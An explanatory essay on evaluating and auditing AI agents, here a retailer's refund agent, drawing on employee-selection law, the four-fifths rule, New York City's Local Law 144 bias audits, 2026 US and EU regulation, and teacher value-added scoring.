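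Suppose the refund test has 60 simple refunds, 25 split shipments and 15 disputes. The clerks think a barely acceptable agent would get 99.5%, 97% and 92% of these right:

60 × 0.995 + 25 × 0.97 + 15 × 0.92 ≈ 97.8

The cut score is therefore 98 out of 100. This fits the retailer's 99% standard because hard cases are more common in the test than among real refunds. If 90% of real refunds are simple, 8% are split shipments and 2% are disputes, the same agent would get 99.2% of them right. The method's weakness is that clerks may find it hard to imagine such an agent, and another panel could arrive at 96. The retailer should record each clerk's estimate so that others can see how much the clerks disagreed.

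In a second method, the evaluator gives the test to candidates of known quality and looks for the score that best separates the acceptable from the unacceptable. This method relies less on imagination, but the retailer would need agents it already knows to be good or bad.

The Guidelines say that a cut score should normally be reasonable and consistent with what employers expect of acceptable workers. For the refund agent, a natural comparison is the accuracy of the clerks who handled refunds before it. If the clerks got 98% of refunds right, the retailer would need another reason to demand 99%, such as the cost of wrong payments. Whatever method it uses, the retailer should set the cut score before it sees which agents pass.

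Research on these questions has advanced since the Guidelines appeared. In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) listed cut scores, criterion measures and the four-fifths rule among the parts to reconsider in any revision.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

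The same calculation works for agents. Suppose the retailer promotes 12 of 20 agents built on one model family and 9 of 20 built on another. The rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule. But if chance alone had decided which 21 of the 40 agents passed, a gap at least this wide would appear about 53% of the time. Moving one promotion from the first family to the second would raise the ratio to 0.91. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 45%, the retailer would need about 170 agents from each family. (The Guidelines make an exception for small numbers and differences that aren't statistically significant.)

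The law protects people, not model families, and one family may be better at refunds. A low ratio between families' promotion rates is useful only as a warning that the grader may be biased, since LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. The retailer can check for this bias with a labelled sample of each family's work. If the grader is unbiased and the test covers the right work, the retailer has no reason to equalise the rates.

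### How the agent treats different customers

Whether the agent serves different groups of people equally well is a separate question, and the law may well apply to it. The four-fifths rule is too lenient for this audit. If the agent handles 98% of requests correctly for customers who write in fluent English and 90% for those who don't, the ratio of success rates is 0.92, which passes easily, even though the second group has five times the error rate. The retailer should compare error rates as well as success rates.

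The mix of requests could also differ between the groups, so a paired test is more convincing. The retailer writes 500 complaints and sends each to a test copy of the agent twice, changing only the customer's name to suggest a different ethnic group. Suppose the agent grants both refunds in 430 pairs, neither in 46, only the first group's in 18, and only the second group's in 6. The impact ratio is 436/448, or 0.97, but chance would split those 24 pairs at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. The retailer can run this test without knowing any real customer's ethnicity, which matters because missing data has damaged the best-known programme of mandatory audits.

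### New York City's mandatory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use in hiring or promotion. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex and race, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human discretion, and in practice each employer decides whether its tool qualifies.

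Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York had posted 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or may have put the report where the investigators didn't find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

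Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If a company let each team choose which agent evaluations to share, the shared results would similarly look better than the full set.

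Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier one than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios. The earlier study had about 30 ratios per distinct report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one that low. An evaluator who compares agents across 30 customer categories should also expect a few low ratios by chance.

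Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result by supposing that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

If 50 people of unknown sex had also applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. The men's rate was 50%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption about the unknown applicants. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

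Some audits had little connection with the tool's actual use. One used scores from a random-number generator as test data. The law also lets employers pool data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Similarly, if a retailer relies on a vendor's pooled results from other shops, those results may not reflect how its refund agent handles its own customers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, permanent copies of old audits, and a version number for every tool. These measures would also suit an internal register of agents.

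### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. An IT vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that there were only 12 test calls, and just two complaints in two years. If most complaints never reach the department, that low count is weak evidence that the hiring tools are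 harmless.

Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that conducts these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to investigate all 17 potential problems. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a larger budget and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

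### US and EU rules in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of disparate-impact law, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. The US federal government has been withdrawing its support for this kind of liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department said in an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of the law to the extent that they allow liability for effects alone.

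According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law in private workplaces, sent a final rule to the White House for review on 16 October. The rule would rescind the commission's version of the Guidelines' interpretive parts. The commission had apparently not published the rule by early December, and the Guidelines remain in place for private employers until it takes effect. The commission is also close to abolishing the annual workforce report whose race and sex categories the New York audits use, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

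Employers still face lawsuits, because liability for disparate impact comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. Former leaders of federal employment agencies argue that the Justice Department relied too heavily on a Supreme Court justice's solo opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Some states, by contrast, are strengthening their own laws. New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect.

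The European Union's AI Act classes many AI systems for hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and allow human oversight, and employers will have to tell workers about the system. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The employment category doesn't cover an agent that only issues refunds, but it could cover an AI system that rates a clerk on catching errors seeded in their queue.

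### Teachers and value-added scores

Teacher evaluation is the closest human precedent for scoring AI agents, because US school districts have used noisy scores to reward and dismiss teachers. A value-added model predicts each pupil's test result from earlier results, and the teacher's score is the average difference between the class's actual and predicted results.

Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, estimated how often value-added scores would misclassify teachers. The journal version, *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models?*, reports error rates of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three when a teacher is compared with the average. A school using three years of data would therefore wrongly single out about one in four average teachers and miss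 about one in four of the teachers it was trying to identify.

The two error rates fit the usual rule that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. With one year of data, an error rate of 35% on both sides means that the cut-off lies about 0.39 standard errors from the average teacher and from the weak one. Three years of data divide the standard error by √3, so the distance becomes 0.67 standard errors and the error rate falls to 25%. To reduce it to 5%, the school would need about 18 years of data, if the teacher's quality stayed the same throughout.

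More data wouldn't remove the bias caused by how schools assign pupils to teachers. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, describes a study in which a value-added model found that pupils' fifth-grade teachers predicted their fourth-grade scores. Those teachers hadn't taught them yet, so the result must have reflected something else, such as which pupils end up in which classes. The retailer can run a similar check. If agent B's customers already complained more than agent A's in the month before either agent started, the agents can't have caused that difference.

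Defenders of value-added scores also have good arguments. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* notes that measures of pupils' progress are generally seen as less biased than raw results for comparing schools with different pupils. In 2014 the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff reported that pupils of teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. Their study followed pupils through school and tax records, which makes it unusually strong criterion-related evidence.

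A noisy score can also be good enough for a decision with mild consequences. Schochet and Chiang put the overall rates at 10% for false positives and 20% for false negatives. If these rates apply and 10 in every 100 teachers are truly weak, the score would flag 17 of the 100, including eight weak teachers. Dismissing all 17 would be indefensible, but a head teacher who visited their classes would find a weak teacher almost half the time, compared with one time in ten for random visits. Similarly, the retailer could use a noisy score to decide which agents to audit more closely.

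Houston's school district used value-added scores as grounds for dismissing teachers. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software and methods secret, so teachers couldn't recompute their own. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim go to trial because this secrecy might deny them due process. A teacher could lose their job because of a data-entry mistake or a bug that no one could find, and correcting one teacher's score could change others'. The court didn't find that the scores were too inaccurate to use, and it rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't check.

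A demoted agent's developers can be in the same position. If the retailer buys its scores from a company that reveals neither the test tasks nor the grader's marks, a demotion may rest on an error that nobody at the retailer can detect. The retailer should insist on enough material to recompute a score before acting on it. If ratings depend on comparisons with other agents, the retailer should recalculate all of them whenever it corrects one agent's result, and review any promotion or demotion based on the old ratings.
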